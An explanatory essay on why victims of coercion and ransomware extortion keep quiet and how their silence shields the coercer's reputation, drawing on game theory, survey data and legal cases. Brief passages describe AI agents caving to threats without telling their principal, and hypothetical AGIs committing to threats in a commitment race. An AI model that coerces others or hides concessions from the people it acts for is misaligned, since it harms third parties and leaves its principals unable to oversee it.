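# Why victims of coercion and extortion keep quiet, and what their silence does to the coercer's reputation

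## What does a coerced party hide, and from whom?

Coercion means using a threat to get someone to do what they would otherwise not do. Extortion is coercion for gain, in which the coercer threatens harm unless the victim hands over money or something else of value. Kidnappers who hold a hostage for ransom do this, as do gangs that charge shopkeepers for "protection" from the gangs' own violence, blackmailers who keep a secret for a fee, and criminals who lock a company's computers and demand payment for the key. Many victims give in, and many of those tell nobody, or tell one or two people and ask them to keep it quiet. Their silence matters outside criminology too, because a common view in the study of trade and conflict, and lately of artificial intelligence, is that anyone who bullies others will get a bad reputation and suffer for it later. A coercer gets that reputation only if someone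 tells others what happened, and the victim is usually the person who knows most about it.

### Extortion and hard bargaining

In extortion, the coercer makes a demand and backs it with a threat. The victim either concedes something (money, data, or a worse deal than it would have had) or refuses. If the victim refuses, the coercer carries out the threat or drops it. If the victim concedes, the coercer may keep its side of the arrangement, for instance by releasing a hostage, or break it by coming back for more.

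*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to make them less attractive, gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Course of events | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat (the default) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
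| Alice threatens and Bob concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob believes the threat, he expects to lose $1,000 by conceding and everything by refusing. But once he has refused, Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button and gain nothing, so her threat works only if Bob believes she would press it anyway.

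Hard bargaining also involves threats. A house buyer who will walk away unless the price comes down is threatening the seller with the loss of a sale. But if the buyer walks away, the seller is back where they were before the two met, whereas Bob ends up far below his starting point. The difference is whether the threatened party ends up worse off than in the default outcome, meaning what would have happened without any threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, put the same idea in terms of motive, saying that the coercer threatens to do something harmful that it would otherwise have no interest in doing.

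The distinction is clear in theory but often hard to apply, because people disagree about the default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests using what a party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interest, but notes that extortion remains hard to define. A supermarket chain might tell a small supplier to cut its prices or lose an order it has held for ten years. If the chain has a cheaper supplier waiting, this is bargaining. If dropping the supplier would hurt the chain too, and it makes the threat only to get a discount, the case looks much more like Alice's button. Outsiders can seldom tell which it was, so a supplier that gave way can describe the discount as an ordinary commercial decision with little risk of being contradicted.

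### Ransomware, data theft and leak sites

Much of the measurable evidence on concealment comes from ransomware, a modern form of extortion. *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026) defines ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data, which the attackers usually hold until the victim pays. An attacker who only encrypts the data can sell only the key to unlock it. Many gangs now copy the data before encrypting it, and some steal it without encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which is known as data-only extortion. Gangs publish stolen files and name their victims on web pages called leak sites. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, gangs host these pages on the dark web, often post a sample of the data as proof, and threaten to release the rest unless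 the victim pays.

According to the security firm Searchlight Cyber, attackers usually get in, find and take valuable data, demand payment by a deadline, list the victim on a leak site if it does not pay, and then publish the data in stages. Some gangs list victims during negotiations, so a listing suggests that a company has refused or delayed payment but doesn't prove either. The absence of a listing is even less informative, since the company may have paid or never been attacked, or the gang may have chosen not to advertise the attack. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, of about $820 million in payments in 2025, even though fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record.

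### The facts and the audiences

A victim can conceal at least five facts: that anyone threatened it, that it conceded, how much it gave, who the coercer was, and whether the coercer kept its word. It has more control over some of these than others. A leak site can expose the threat even if the victim wants it hidden. But the amount of a ransom may be known only to the two sides and whoever negotiated between them, and a coercer that has just been paid well may be as happy as the victim to keep the amount secret.

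Different facts are useful to different audiences. Other coercers want to know who pays, and how much. Other potential victims benefit more from knowing who the coercer is and what happened to people who refused. Police and regulators need enough information to trace the coercer or warn the next target. An insurer needs to know the amount if the victim wants its money back. Customers and investors mostly want to know how bad the damage is and whether management could have prevented it.

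A coerced agent may hide the coercion from its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which Bob hands some business decisions to an AI agent, and Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. If the agent gives way, Bob loses the market, and unless the agent tells him why, he may think the retreat was a sensible commercial decision. A branch manager who quietly pays off a local gang out of petty cash leaves head office in much the same position.

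A coerced party can report a threat or concession confidentially to an authority, an insurer or a principal, or disclose it publicly, which makes it available to anyone who looks.

The British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) did both in 2025, for different facts. Intruders got into its systems on 17 April by impersonating someone, and the company noticed on 19 April. Over the next few days it alerted the National Crime Agency (NCA), the National Cyber Security Centre and several regulators, and on 22 April it told the public. In July its chairman, Archie Norman, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He spoke freely about how the attackers got in and about the expected loss of £300 million in profit before insurance. He also named the ransomware operation DragonForce as one of the parties M&S believed responsible.

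When an MP asked whether M&S had paid a ransom, Norman said the company was not discussing its dealings with the attackers, but that the matter was "fully shared with the NCA and the relevant authorities". He refused to answer because the police investigation was still live and because he did not want to add to the publicity the attackers were already getting by contacting the BBC. The company's general counsel added that it was in almost daily contact with its insurers. M&S has never said that it paid, and its refusal to answer doesn't show whether it did. Norman did say that by the time a demand arrives, the systems are already compromised and need rebuilding anyway, which is a reason to doubt the value of paying. M&S thus told the police what it kept from MPs, rival retailers and other extortionists.

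Other companies may hide even the attack itself. Norman said at the same hearing that he had been told of two large British companies that had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. He acknowledged that this was hearsay, as evidence of unreported attacks probably has to be.

### Three reputations of a coercer

What the audiences learn feeds the coercer's reputation, or rather three reputations that the word tends to run together.

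A reputation for resolve is the belief that the coercer carries out its threats when refused. It lets Alice collect from Bob without carrying out her threat. Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting* models how such a belief forms. Players meet in a finite series of battles, and each knows privately whether it is a rational player or an automaton that always fights with everything it has. In equilibrium, the rational players also fight all-out in the early battles, even though the battle itself doesn't justify the effort, because looking like an automaton intimidates later rivals. An extortionist who ruins a stubborn victim at a loss may be doing so for the same reason.

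A coercer has a reputation for reliability when people believe it keeps its promises once paid. People have little reason to pay kidnappers who kill hostages after receiving the ransom. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, makes this point about ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data.

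Lastly, a reputation for predation is the belief that the coercer threatens those who deal with it, which gives them reason to avoid or punish it. This is what people ordinarily mean by a bad name. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a coercer who makes threats is seen as uncooperative and can lose future trade, but also that carrying out threats may earn a mafia respect or a school bully status. According to the paper, the effect on third parties is probably bad for the coercer in most cases, though this is far from clear. The effect depends a good deal on what the coercer has to lose. A trading firm suffers if its willing partners leave, whereas a ransomware gang has no such partners among its victims.

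A coercer's reputations for resolve, reliability and predation rest on different evidence. A coercer shows resolve only when a victim refuses and the harm follows, which a gang with a leak site can publicise itself. Evidence of reliability comes mainly from people who paid. Evidence of predation requires only knowing that the coercer made the threat. A victim that concedes and says nothing therefore withholds what it knows about the coercer's reliability and predation, and leaves the coercer's resolve untested.

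### The commitment race and the reply from reputation

This is most worrying when threats are easy to make credible. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose solely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether someone maliciously created the choice they face. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, since by then giving in is the better option. Both traits reward whoever commits first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no sensible choice except to swerve. The result is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat or demand before the other does. Being first means that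 the other side learns of your commitment before making its own, which has little to do with when each commitment was made.

The danger is that both sides irrevocably commit themselves to incompatible positions. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broad human-level or greater ability) that separately bind themselves to punish any bully. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which divides a surplus to maximise the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two formulas give different answers in many disputes, so when the systems finally meet, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he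 is not certain that the problem is a big one.

An obvious reply is that coercion damages the coercer's reputation. A coercer's counterparts are all the parties that deal with it or its victim, now or later. An agent that extracts a concession from one counterpart must go on dealing with the others, who can shun it, charge it more or combine against it. If those losses exceed the concession, committing to aggressive demands is a bad policy even for an agent with no scruples. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) states the general principle that reputation is a valuable asset, which an agent can put up as collateral for good behaviour even in passing encounters.

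Kokotajlo accepts part of the reply. He writes that in most ordinary circumstances the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate, and that even a purely calculating child will refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if paying would invite much more bullying. But the child is protecting its own reputation as someone who does not pay, and the reply also requires that the bully's reputation suffer. Kokotajlo also doubts that the restraint would carry over to AGIs, whose threats may be more devastating and who may be harder to punish. Repeated dealings do not rule out coercion either. The folk theorem for repeated games shows that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, provided that each gets at least what it could secure by itself, and in some of those outcomes one player dictates terms to the rest. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*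 adds that good conduct when little is at stake is weak evidence of how a player will act when the stakes are high, especially if the winner might eliminate the other players and so have no future dealings to protect.

These objections concern the strength of the punishment, but counterparts must first learn of the coercion before they can punish it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes in passing that reputation can restrain an agent if it meets the same parties again, or if outsiders can see its history. Experimenters can supply that history themselves, so that no victim has to come forward. In one condition of *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, a test of agents built on large language models, each agent meets a new partner every round and is shown that partner's past interactions.

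Outside the laboratory, conditions are usually closer to what game theorists call private monitoring, a repeated interaction in which each party sees only part of what the others did. In the model of *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023), every player acts, nobody sees the actions directly, and each player receives a private signal whose probability depends on what everyone did. Each player then sends a public message based on its signal. In extortion, the victim's signal is unmistakable, a bystander's may show nothing unusual, and the victim's message can be "nothing happened". *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) treats a harsher case, in which players can observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network, so news has to travel through intermediaries. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey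 of such models, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that how far cooperation can extend depends partly on what information people have.

The threat of lost business can make coercion unprofitable even when most victims stay quiet, provided the coercer has enough other counterparts. If a concession is worth *g* to the coercer, each of *n* other counterparts would withdraw business worth *L* on hearing of the coercion, and the victim makes it public with probability *s*, then coercion loses on average when *s* × *n* × *L* is greater than *g*. With invented values of *g* = 100, *L* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, this happens if slightly more than one victim in ten speaks. With only 50 counterparts, the coercer still gains even if disclosure is certain. Repeated coercion also raises the risk of exposure. If a coercer threatens twenty victims and each independently has a one in ten chance of speaking, the chance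 that at least one speaks is about 88%. But their decisions are probably not independent, because victims of the same coercer tend to fear the same things. If one common fear keeps them all quiet, twenty victims are hardly more likely to expose the coercer than one.

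## How often do victims of extortion keep quiet?

Estimates of the share of ransomware victims that report to the authorities range from 4% to 97%. Much of the gap comes from who answered the question and what the researchers counted as reporting. One study counts a call to the police for advice, and another probably counts a legally required notice to a regulator. A third figure counts only public announcements. Many of the numbers come from companies that sell protection against ransomware or help dealing with it.

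### The view from inside Hive

When the authorities shut down the ransomware gang Hive in January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of its victims had reported to law enforcement. Of the available figures, this one depends least on victims' willingness to talk, because the FBI worked from Hive's own records and could count victims who stayed silent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, and FBI agents had been inside its network since late July 2022. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* describes how the agents used Hive's control panel to identify victims and give them decryption keys, more than 300 to victims then under attack and over 1,000 to earlier ones.

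It is less certain what the 20% is a share of. Kochman (2023), in *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, took Wray to mean Hive's victims worldwide and reports to any government authority. Axios, in *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), took him to mean reports to law enforcement during the seven months of the operation. About 300 victims had reported if he meant all 1,500, but only about 60 if he meant the 300 or so who were attacked while the FBI was watching. The FBI may also have missed some reports. It worked with Europol and with police in a dozen other countries, which leaves more than 60 countries where a victim could have gone to the police without the FBI hearing of it.

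The Record adds that victims were paying instead of coming forward. Some surely were, but the 20% figure doesn't measure how many. Silent victims may have restored their systems from backups or written off the data, and during the operation some were using keys the FBI had given them.

### What victims tell researchers

For *To report or not to report*, Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025) invited 6,664 Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized firms to take a survey in the autumn of 2023, and 2,685 gave usable answers. Of these, 189 said that ransomware had at some time locked their company's files or devices and that the attackers had demanded a ransom. The study counted any contact with an organisation after the attack as reporting, including a request for advice. Even with this broad definition, only 17.5% of the victims had contacted the police, and eight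 people (4.2%) had made an official report. A security company or IT provider had been contacted by 60.8%, while 27.5% had contacted no organisation at all.

Not all of this silence is concealment, since about half of those who didn't go to the police said they had solved the problem themselves or with someone's help. The researchers warn that some victims may have been unwilling to admit an attack even in an anonymous survey, so the 189 may not include the most secretive ones. Earlier studies the researchers reviewed estimated that 77% to 95% of ransomware incidents never reach the police, so the Dutch result is fairly typical.

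The same survey shows that people's stated intentions to report an attack deserve little weight. When presented with a hypothetical attack, 92.2% of the 2,496 respondents who had never been victims said they would contact the police.

Sophos, which sells security software, got almost the opposite result from real victims. Adam's *The role of law enforcement in remediating ransomware attacks* describes a survey that Sophos commissioned in early 2024 of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 14 countries, all at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Of the 2,974 whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, 97% said they had reported it to "law enforcement and/or official bodies". The lowest national rate was 90%, in Australia.

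The Dutch and Sophos samples barely overlap. Nearly half of the Dutch victims were freelancers, and only three had 50 or more employees. Matthijsse and colleagues cite national statistics showing that larger Dutch companies report more often than small ones. "Official bodies" is also a wider category than the police. If a hospital tells a data protection regulator about stolen patient records because the law requires it, it has presumably reported in Sophos's sense, even if the police never hear of the attack.

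Sophos's findings are harder to reconcile with the FBI's. According to Axios, most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, and Sophos found that organisations in largely public sectors such as health and education almost always report. Sophos also found that 58% of respondents whose data had been encrypted said the authorities had helped them recover it. Yet Wray, announcing the 1,300 Hive keys, said he was not sure the FBI had ever helped victims on that scale before. Either authorities elsewhere are much more useful than this suggests, or many respondents did not know exactly who had been told and who had helped. The 97% figure is probably far too high an estimate of how many victims go to the police.

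### What a police register can count

Between April 2025 and March 2026, 323 organisations reported ransomware to Report Fraud, the British national reporting service run by the City of London Police, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware*. Of these, 175 were small or medium-sized. The 323 organisations lost £270,000 in total, an average of about £840 each. Computer Weekly takes the low total as a sign of how much goes unreported.

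Part of the explanation may be that the biggest victims report elsewhere. Marks & Spencer expected to lose £300 million from its attack in the same period, more than a thousand times the Report Fraud total, so the total evidently does not include that loss, even though M&S did not keep the attack quiet. Other organisations may have reported before they knew how much the attack would cost them.

The register also doesn't show how many British victims there are in total, so the 323 organisations could be half of them or a fiftieth. The British government has not supplied that total either. Help Net Security quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that "significant cases of ransomware may currently go unreported each year", which gives no proportion.

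### Leak sites and the missing payers

BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to prevent data theft, is the source of the widely repeated claim that 86% of ransomware attacks in 2025 went undisclosed. According to SecurityBrief UK, gangs named 7,079 victims on leak sites that year, and BlackFog found 1,174 publicly disclosed incidents. The 86% is the leak-site victims' share of the combined total.

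An "undisclosed" attack in this count is therefore one that the gang announced and the victim did not. Anyone could have read all 7,079 names on the leak sites, and any of those victims may have told the police, an insurer and its customers in private. The 86% is a reasonable guide to how rarely companies volunteer news of an attack, but it doesn't measure how many hide an attack from the authorities, let alone how many hide a payment.

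Some of the 7,079 listed victims may not have been attacked by the gang that named them, or by anyone. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, the annual report by Chainalysis (2026), warns that some leak-site claims are false. Arete, an incident response firm quoted in the report, saw several gangs repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites. If a fifth of the listings were false, BlackFog's share would fall only from 86% to 83%.

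The absence of quiet payers from leak sites is more serious, because victims pay partly to stay off them. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 companies, and 300 pay while 700 refuse. The gang lists 560 of the companies that refuse, along with 15 that eventually pay, because it got impatient during negotiations with them. The other 285 payers stay unknown unless they speak up. A researcher studying the site would find that fewer than 3% of the 575 listed victims paid, although the true rate is 30%.

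Researchers cannot assume that every victim missing from a gang's leak site paid. S-RM's *Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* describes several cases in which a gang never published the data of a client that had refused to pay, and a newer gang, NightSpire, that published data during negotiations. S-RM sells help with responding to attacks, and it knows about these cases because the victims were its clients.

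Customers and staff tend to notice when encryption stops a company's systems from working. TechRadar's *Reported ransomware incidents are just the tip of the iceberg*, an opinion piece by BlackFog's chief executive, points out that data theft causes no such disruption, so a company can pay without anyone outside the company knowing. BlackFog sells software to prevent such theft, but the point is sound. As gangs move from encryption to theft, outsiders will find it harder to spot the victims that pay.

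### What the gangs' own records add

A ransomware gang knows who paid, so its internal records could in principle reveal the payers that leak sites leave out. Internal chats leaked from the Conti gang in 2022 and from Black Basta in 2025. Police seized the systems of LockBit, for a time one of the most active gangs, in February 2024, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* describes a hack that exposed more of LockBit's internal data in May 2025.

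The clearest finding came from the police operation against LockBit. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), police found that the gang still held data stolen from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Coveware, which like S-RM sells incident response, says many advisers had recommended paying because LockBit seemed unlikely to publish a payer's data. That advice looked reasonable given the outcomes visible at the time, which fits the idea that payers mostly stayed off the site.

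To count hidden payers from such records, a researcher would have to identify each payer, check whether the gang had ever listed it, and look for any public statement by the victim. The count would still cover only one gang, and it would miss victims that had reported confidentially. The LockBit discovery shows that some payers' secrets were in the gang's files, but it doesn't show what share of payers had kept the payment secret from everyone else.

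Victims also don't intend these exposures. FGS Global, a communications firm that contributed to S-RM's report, lists the ways a payment can become public: police action against a gang, leaks after a takedown, and insiders who talk when a group splits up. All of these come from the coercer's side. FGS Global advises companies on what to say during an attack, and its list suggests that it rarely expects a client to announce a payment voluntarily.

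### How many victims pay?

The number of silent payers also depends on how many victims pay, and S-RM and Chainalysis have published rates that seem very different. S-RM counts its own extortion cases, while Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments to the gangs. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives Chainalysis's rates for 2025 and earlier years.

| Share that paid | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
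|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as given by TechRadar | 78.9% | not given | 62.8% | 28% |
| S-RM, own extortion cases | 27.6% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 24.3% |

For 2024 Chainalysis's rate is more than four times S-RM's. Between 2024 and 2025 the two also move in opposite directions.

S-RM's calculation is simple because it knows how each of its own cases ended, but its clients are not a random sample. It handled over 800 incidents in 2025, of which 45% involved ransomware, so the 24.3% is based on about 360 cases. If the 2024 sample was similar in size, a ten-point rise is unlikely to be pure chance. But S-RM's clients, or the gangs it faced, may have differed between the two years.

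Chainalysis has to estimate the number of victims, and it links its record-low payment rate to a 50% rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on leak sites. If it divides payments by claims, quiet payers raise the rate because they count among the payments but not the claims. In the example above, 300 payments and 575 listings would give a payment rate of 52% instead of 30%. False and recycled listings lower the rate. If Chainalysis uses this method, a 50% rise in claims would cut the 2024 rate from 62.8% to about 42% even if the number of payments stayed the same. For the rate to reach 28%, the number of payments would also have to fall by about a third.

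The rate for the latest year is also provisional. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis first put 2024 payments at $813 million, then raised the total to $892 million after finding more. Chainalysis expects its 2025 figure of about $820 million to reach $900 million in the same way, so some of the apparent fall in payments may disappear.

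Estimates of how many victims paid agree much more closely for 2025 than for earlier years. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23% of victims in Coveware's data paid in the third quarter. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, put the global rate at 25% to 27% in the second quarter. Sophos (2026) reports that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, which happened in 56% of attacks. If nobody else paid, the rate across all attacks was about 27%. Overall, probably about a quarter of the organisations attacked paid. The rate may have fallen since. Coveware reported a record low among its clients for the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% paying when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it.

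Very small firms seem to pay less often. Only 13 of the 189 Dutch victims (6.9%) had paid, and nine in ten had backups.

All of these payment rates except the Dutch one come from companies with something to sell, including Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing. The companies have no obvious common interest in reporting a rate of one quarter, so their agreement makes that figure somewhat more credible. But Coveware, S-RM and Chainalysis would all miss a victim that hires no outside help and pays an address that no investigator has linked to a gang. An anonymous survey might catch such a payment if the respondent knows about it and is willing to admit the attack.

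### Silent victims and silent payers

Most of the estimates above concern silent victims, who tell nobody about the attack. A silent payer is a victim who gave in and hid the payment, but who may have been open about the attack.

The FBI's reporting rate and the usual payment rate together set loose limits on how many payers avoid the police. Suppose that out of 100 victims, 20 report to the police and 25 pay. If all 20 who report also pay, 5 payers do not report. If none of the 20 pay, all 25 payers do not report. So if Hive's victims paid at about the rate that others do now, between a fifth and all of the payers didn't tell the police. If the reporting rate is instead Sophos's 97%, at most 3 victims in 100 could have paid without telling the police.

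Narrowing that range requires data on payment and reporting for the same victims. Matthijsse and colleagues had both, and estimated that the odds of contacting an organisation other than the police were about a quarter as high for payers as for other victims. But the data included only 13 payers, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.118), so it could easily be chance. Australia may eventually have better data, since it now requires businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*.

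A rough calculation can show how many victims paid a ransom without publicly disclosing the attack. Dividing Chainalysis's $820 million by S-RM's average ransom of $296,000 gives about 2,800 payments in 2025, while taking 28% of the victims named on leak sites gives about 2,000. BlackFog found only 1,174 attacks that became public other than through a leak site. Even if all those victims had paid, 800 to 1,600 payments would have come from victims that never publicly disclosed the attack. If only about a quarter paid, which is the usual rate, about 300 payers had made the attack public, or 11% to 15% of all payers.

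These numbers are uncertain. Coveware's average ransom nearly tripled in one quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, mainly because a few law firms paid large sums to keep clients' legal records from being published. If the 2025 average was higher than assumed, there were fewer payments and so fewer silent payers. BlackFog may also have missed disclosures in local newspapers or in languages it does not follow. A company that announces an attack can still refuse to discuss the ransom, as M&S did, so the share of payers that publicly admit paying must be lower than the share that disclose the attack.

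The earlier formula for when lost business makes coercion unprofitable used *s* for the probability that a victim makes the coercion public. The rough calculation gives an *s* of a little over one in ten for ransomware victims that pay. *s* matters much less for victims that refuse, because the gang often publishes their names itself.

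## What does a victim risk by speaking?

If only about one paying victim in ten makes the attack public, the rest presumably expect to lose something by speaking. Some fear that news of a payment will bring further demands, or that the coercer will retaliate. But many of the risks come from people uninvolved in the extortion, such as customers, colleagues, regulators and courts.

Victims describe these costs in the Home Office's *The experiences and impacts of ransomware attacks on individuals and organisations* (2025). The polling company Ipsos interviewed 39 British ransomware victims in early 2023, 27 of them representing businesses, charities or public bodies and 12 of them private individuals. Ipsos found some of them through Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, and two-thirds of the cases had reached Action Fraud, so the sample probably includes few victims who told nobody.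 Only three organisations had paid, and one business would not say outright that it had, even in an anonymous interview. After describing a month of negotiation, its representative said only that it "took all steps necessary" to protect its customers' data.

### Customers, colleagues and shame

Senior managers feared for their organisations' reputations. Most of the organisations suffered little or no reputational damage, but most had also hidden the attack from outsiders, so this doesn't show that the fear was groundless. Businesses told clients they were having "tech issues", and some schools told parents about "computer-based problems". Two organisations were still struggling with damage to their reputations months or years later. However, attacks that become known are often the worst ones, so some of that damage may have come from the attack itself rather than the publicity.

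The evidence on lost customers is also hard to interpret. One small business lost its main client and shrank from nearly £250,000 to about £20,000. But the Home Office study lists this among the losses of firms that could not operate after an attack, so silence might not have saved the client. Another business found that its clients' passports and police records had leaked onto the dark web. It told only those clients, and said it kept winning new business. Listed companies must also consider their share price.

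A company that tells only a few partners about an attack may still end up making it public. An attack on the British food manufacturer KP Snacks became public in 2022 after the company wrote to its distributors (Hüsch, 2024, *Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted*).

Individual managers and staff have their own reasons to keep quiet. At one company in the Home Office study, an outside review had warned of security weaknesses several years before the attack, and the IT manager at the time had not acted on any of its recommendations. A frank account of the attack would have had to mention this. IT staff elsewhere described guilt and embarrassment, and one IT worker admitted that this was partly why they had not reported an attack on their own computer. Based on 42 interviews with victims and specialists, Hüsch found that a culture of blame at work makes the experience of an attack worse.

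People gave Ipsos other reasons besides shame for not reporting. Some did not know where to report, and others thought that their case was too small or that they would be wasting police time. Silence also caused problems at one school, where the lawyers advised managers to say nothing and staff who could see that something was wrong began to feel that the managers were hiding things from them.

### Fines, sanctions and lawsuits

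A company that loses other people's data may have broken the law by protecting it badly. Reporting the loss to a regulator can lead to a fine, but hiding it can be worse. British organisations have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). One business in the Home Office study did not know this, and the ICO took action against it after linking data on the dark web to the attack. A company can't control when stolen data surfaces, so fear of a fine is a poor reason to hide the theft.

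Paying can also be illegal, because sanctions laws forbid payments to listed people and groups. A victim often cannot tell who is behind a gang's name, and the US Treasury can fine a payer that did not know the payee was under sanctions. The Treasury counts a prompt report to law enforcement in the payer's favor. This gives a company some reason to tell the police, but it still has good reason to keep the payment secret from everyone else. Even where paying is legal, people often see it as supporting crime or defying compliance rules. Computer Weekly gives this as the reason so few British firms admit to paying, but it inferred this from low reporting figures and did not survey the silent firms.

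In the United States, companies also worry about lawsuits from customers. According to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, class actions have increased along with the number of notable breaches. To win, customers usually need evidence that the company was careless, and the best evidence may be the report the company's own investigators write after the attack.

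### How lawyers shape the record

American law offers two ways to keep such a report out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer, and work-product immunity protects material that they or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can cover a forensic firm's investigation of how intruders got in if a lawyer hires the firm to help give legal advice. A breached company therefore has a reason to call a lawyer first and let the lawyer run the investigation.

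Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, examined what this does to the written record. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They looked for lawyers at firms that insurers had approved to help policyholders and at large firms with cybersecurity practices, and followed up interviewees' recommendations. They took notes instead of recording because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or cause them to withdraw. Afterwards they sent their findings to all participants for correction.

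None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list everything the client had done wrong. One lawyer used to have reports written in about three-quarters of cases, but began going without one in at least three-quarters after a court ruled against the bank Capital One in a 2020 dispute over such a report.

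When lawyers do allow a report, they often edit it heavily. One asked investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs, and a former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days over whether he could call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the client had defended itself well, so the worst failures are the least likely to be written up, even for the company's own staff.

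Lawyers also often refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can forfeit the privilege. Congress addressed part of this problem in a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents to the federal government and lets them keep their privilege when they do. The position on insurers was less clear, because no court had ruled directly on whether a company loses privilege by sharing documents with its cyber insurer.

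The lawyers' caution has some basis. Greenwald (2025), in *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, covers twelve cases since 2015. In nine, courts forced companies to hand over their consultants' material. The companies that kept theirs private had run two separate investigations, one to support the lawyers and one to find and fix the problem.

But Schwarcz and colleagues also point out that lawsuits are less common after ransomware attacks than after thefts of personal data. Lawyers and insurers developed their habits in response to data theft, then carried them over to ransomware. The researchers also mention a more cynical explanation, that stressing confidentiality keeps lawyers in charge of the response. Interviews cannot show how common these practices are, but they do suggest that some ransomware victims keep quiet for fear of lawsuits that nobody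 would have brought.

When a company hides its own mistakes, it also hides evidence about the attacker. One lawyer complained that lawyers on the other side of a case would not share indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other companies recognise the same intruder. A full account of the attack would also reveal the company's failures, so the company withholds it even though it has no wish to protect the attacker.

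### Uber's payment to its hackers

So far "the victim" has meant a whole company, but a few managers usually decide whether to speak, and their interests may differ from the company's. The best-documented example is a payment that the ride-hailing company Uber made in 2016, described in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the judgment on the appeal by Uber's former security chief.

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in publicly visible code and downloaded data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began investigating Uber's data security. In 2015 Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, as chief security officer. He gave the FTC a presentation on the company's security and testified before it on subjects including encryption.

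In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private code repository, found more keys of the same kind, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

Sullivan and colleagues decided to track the hackers down and press them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and in return they agreed to delete the data and keep quiet. The agreements presented the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws. They left out that the hackers had downloaded data. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms. Uber then investigated further and had them sign again in their real names.

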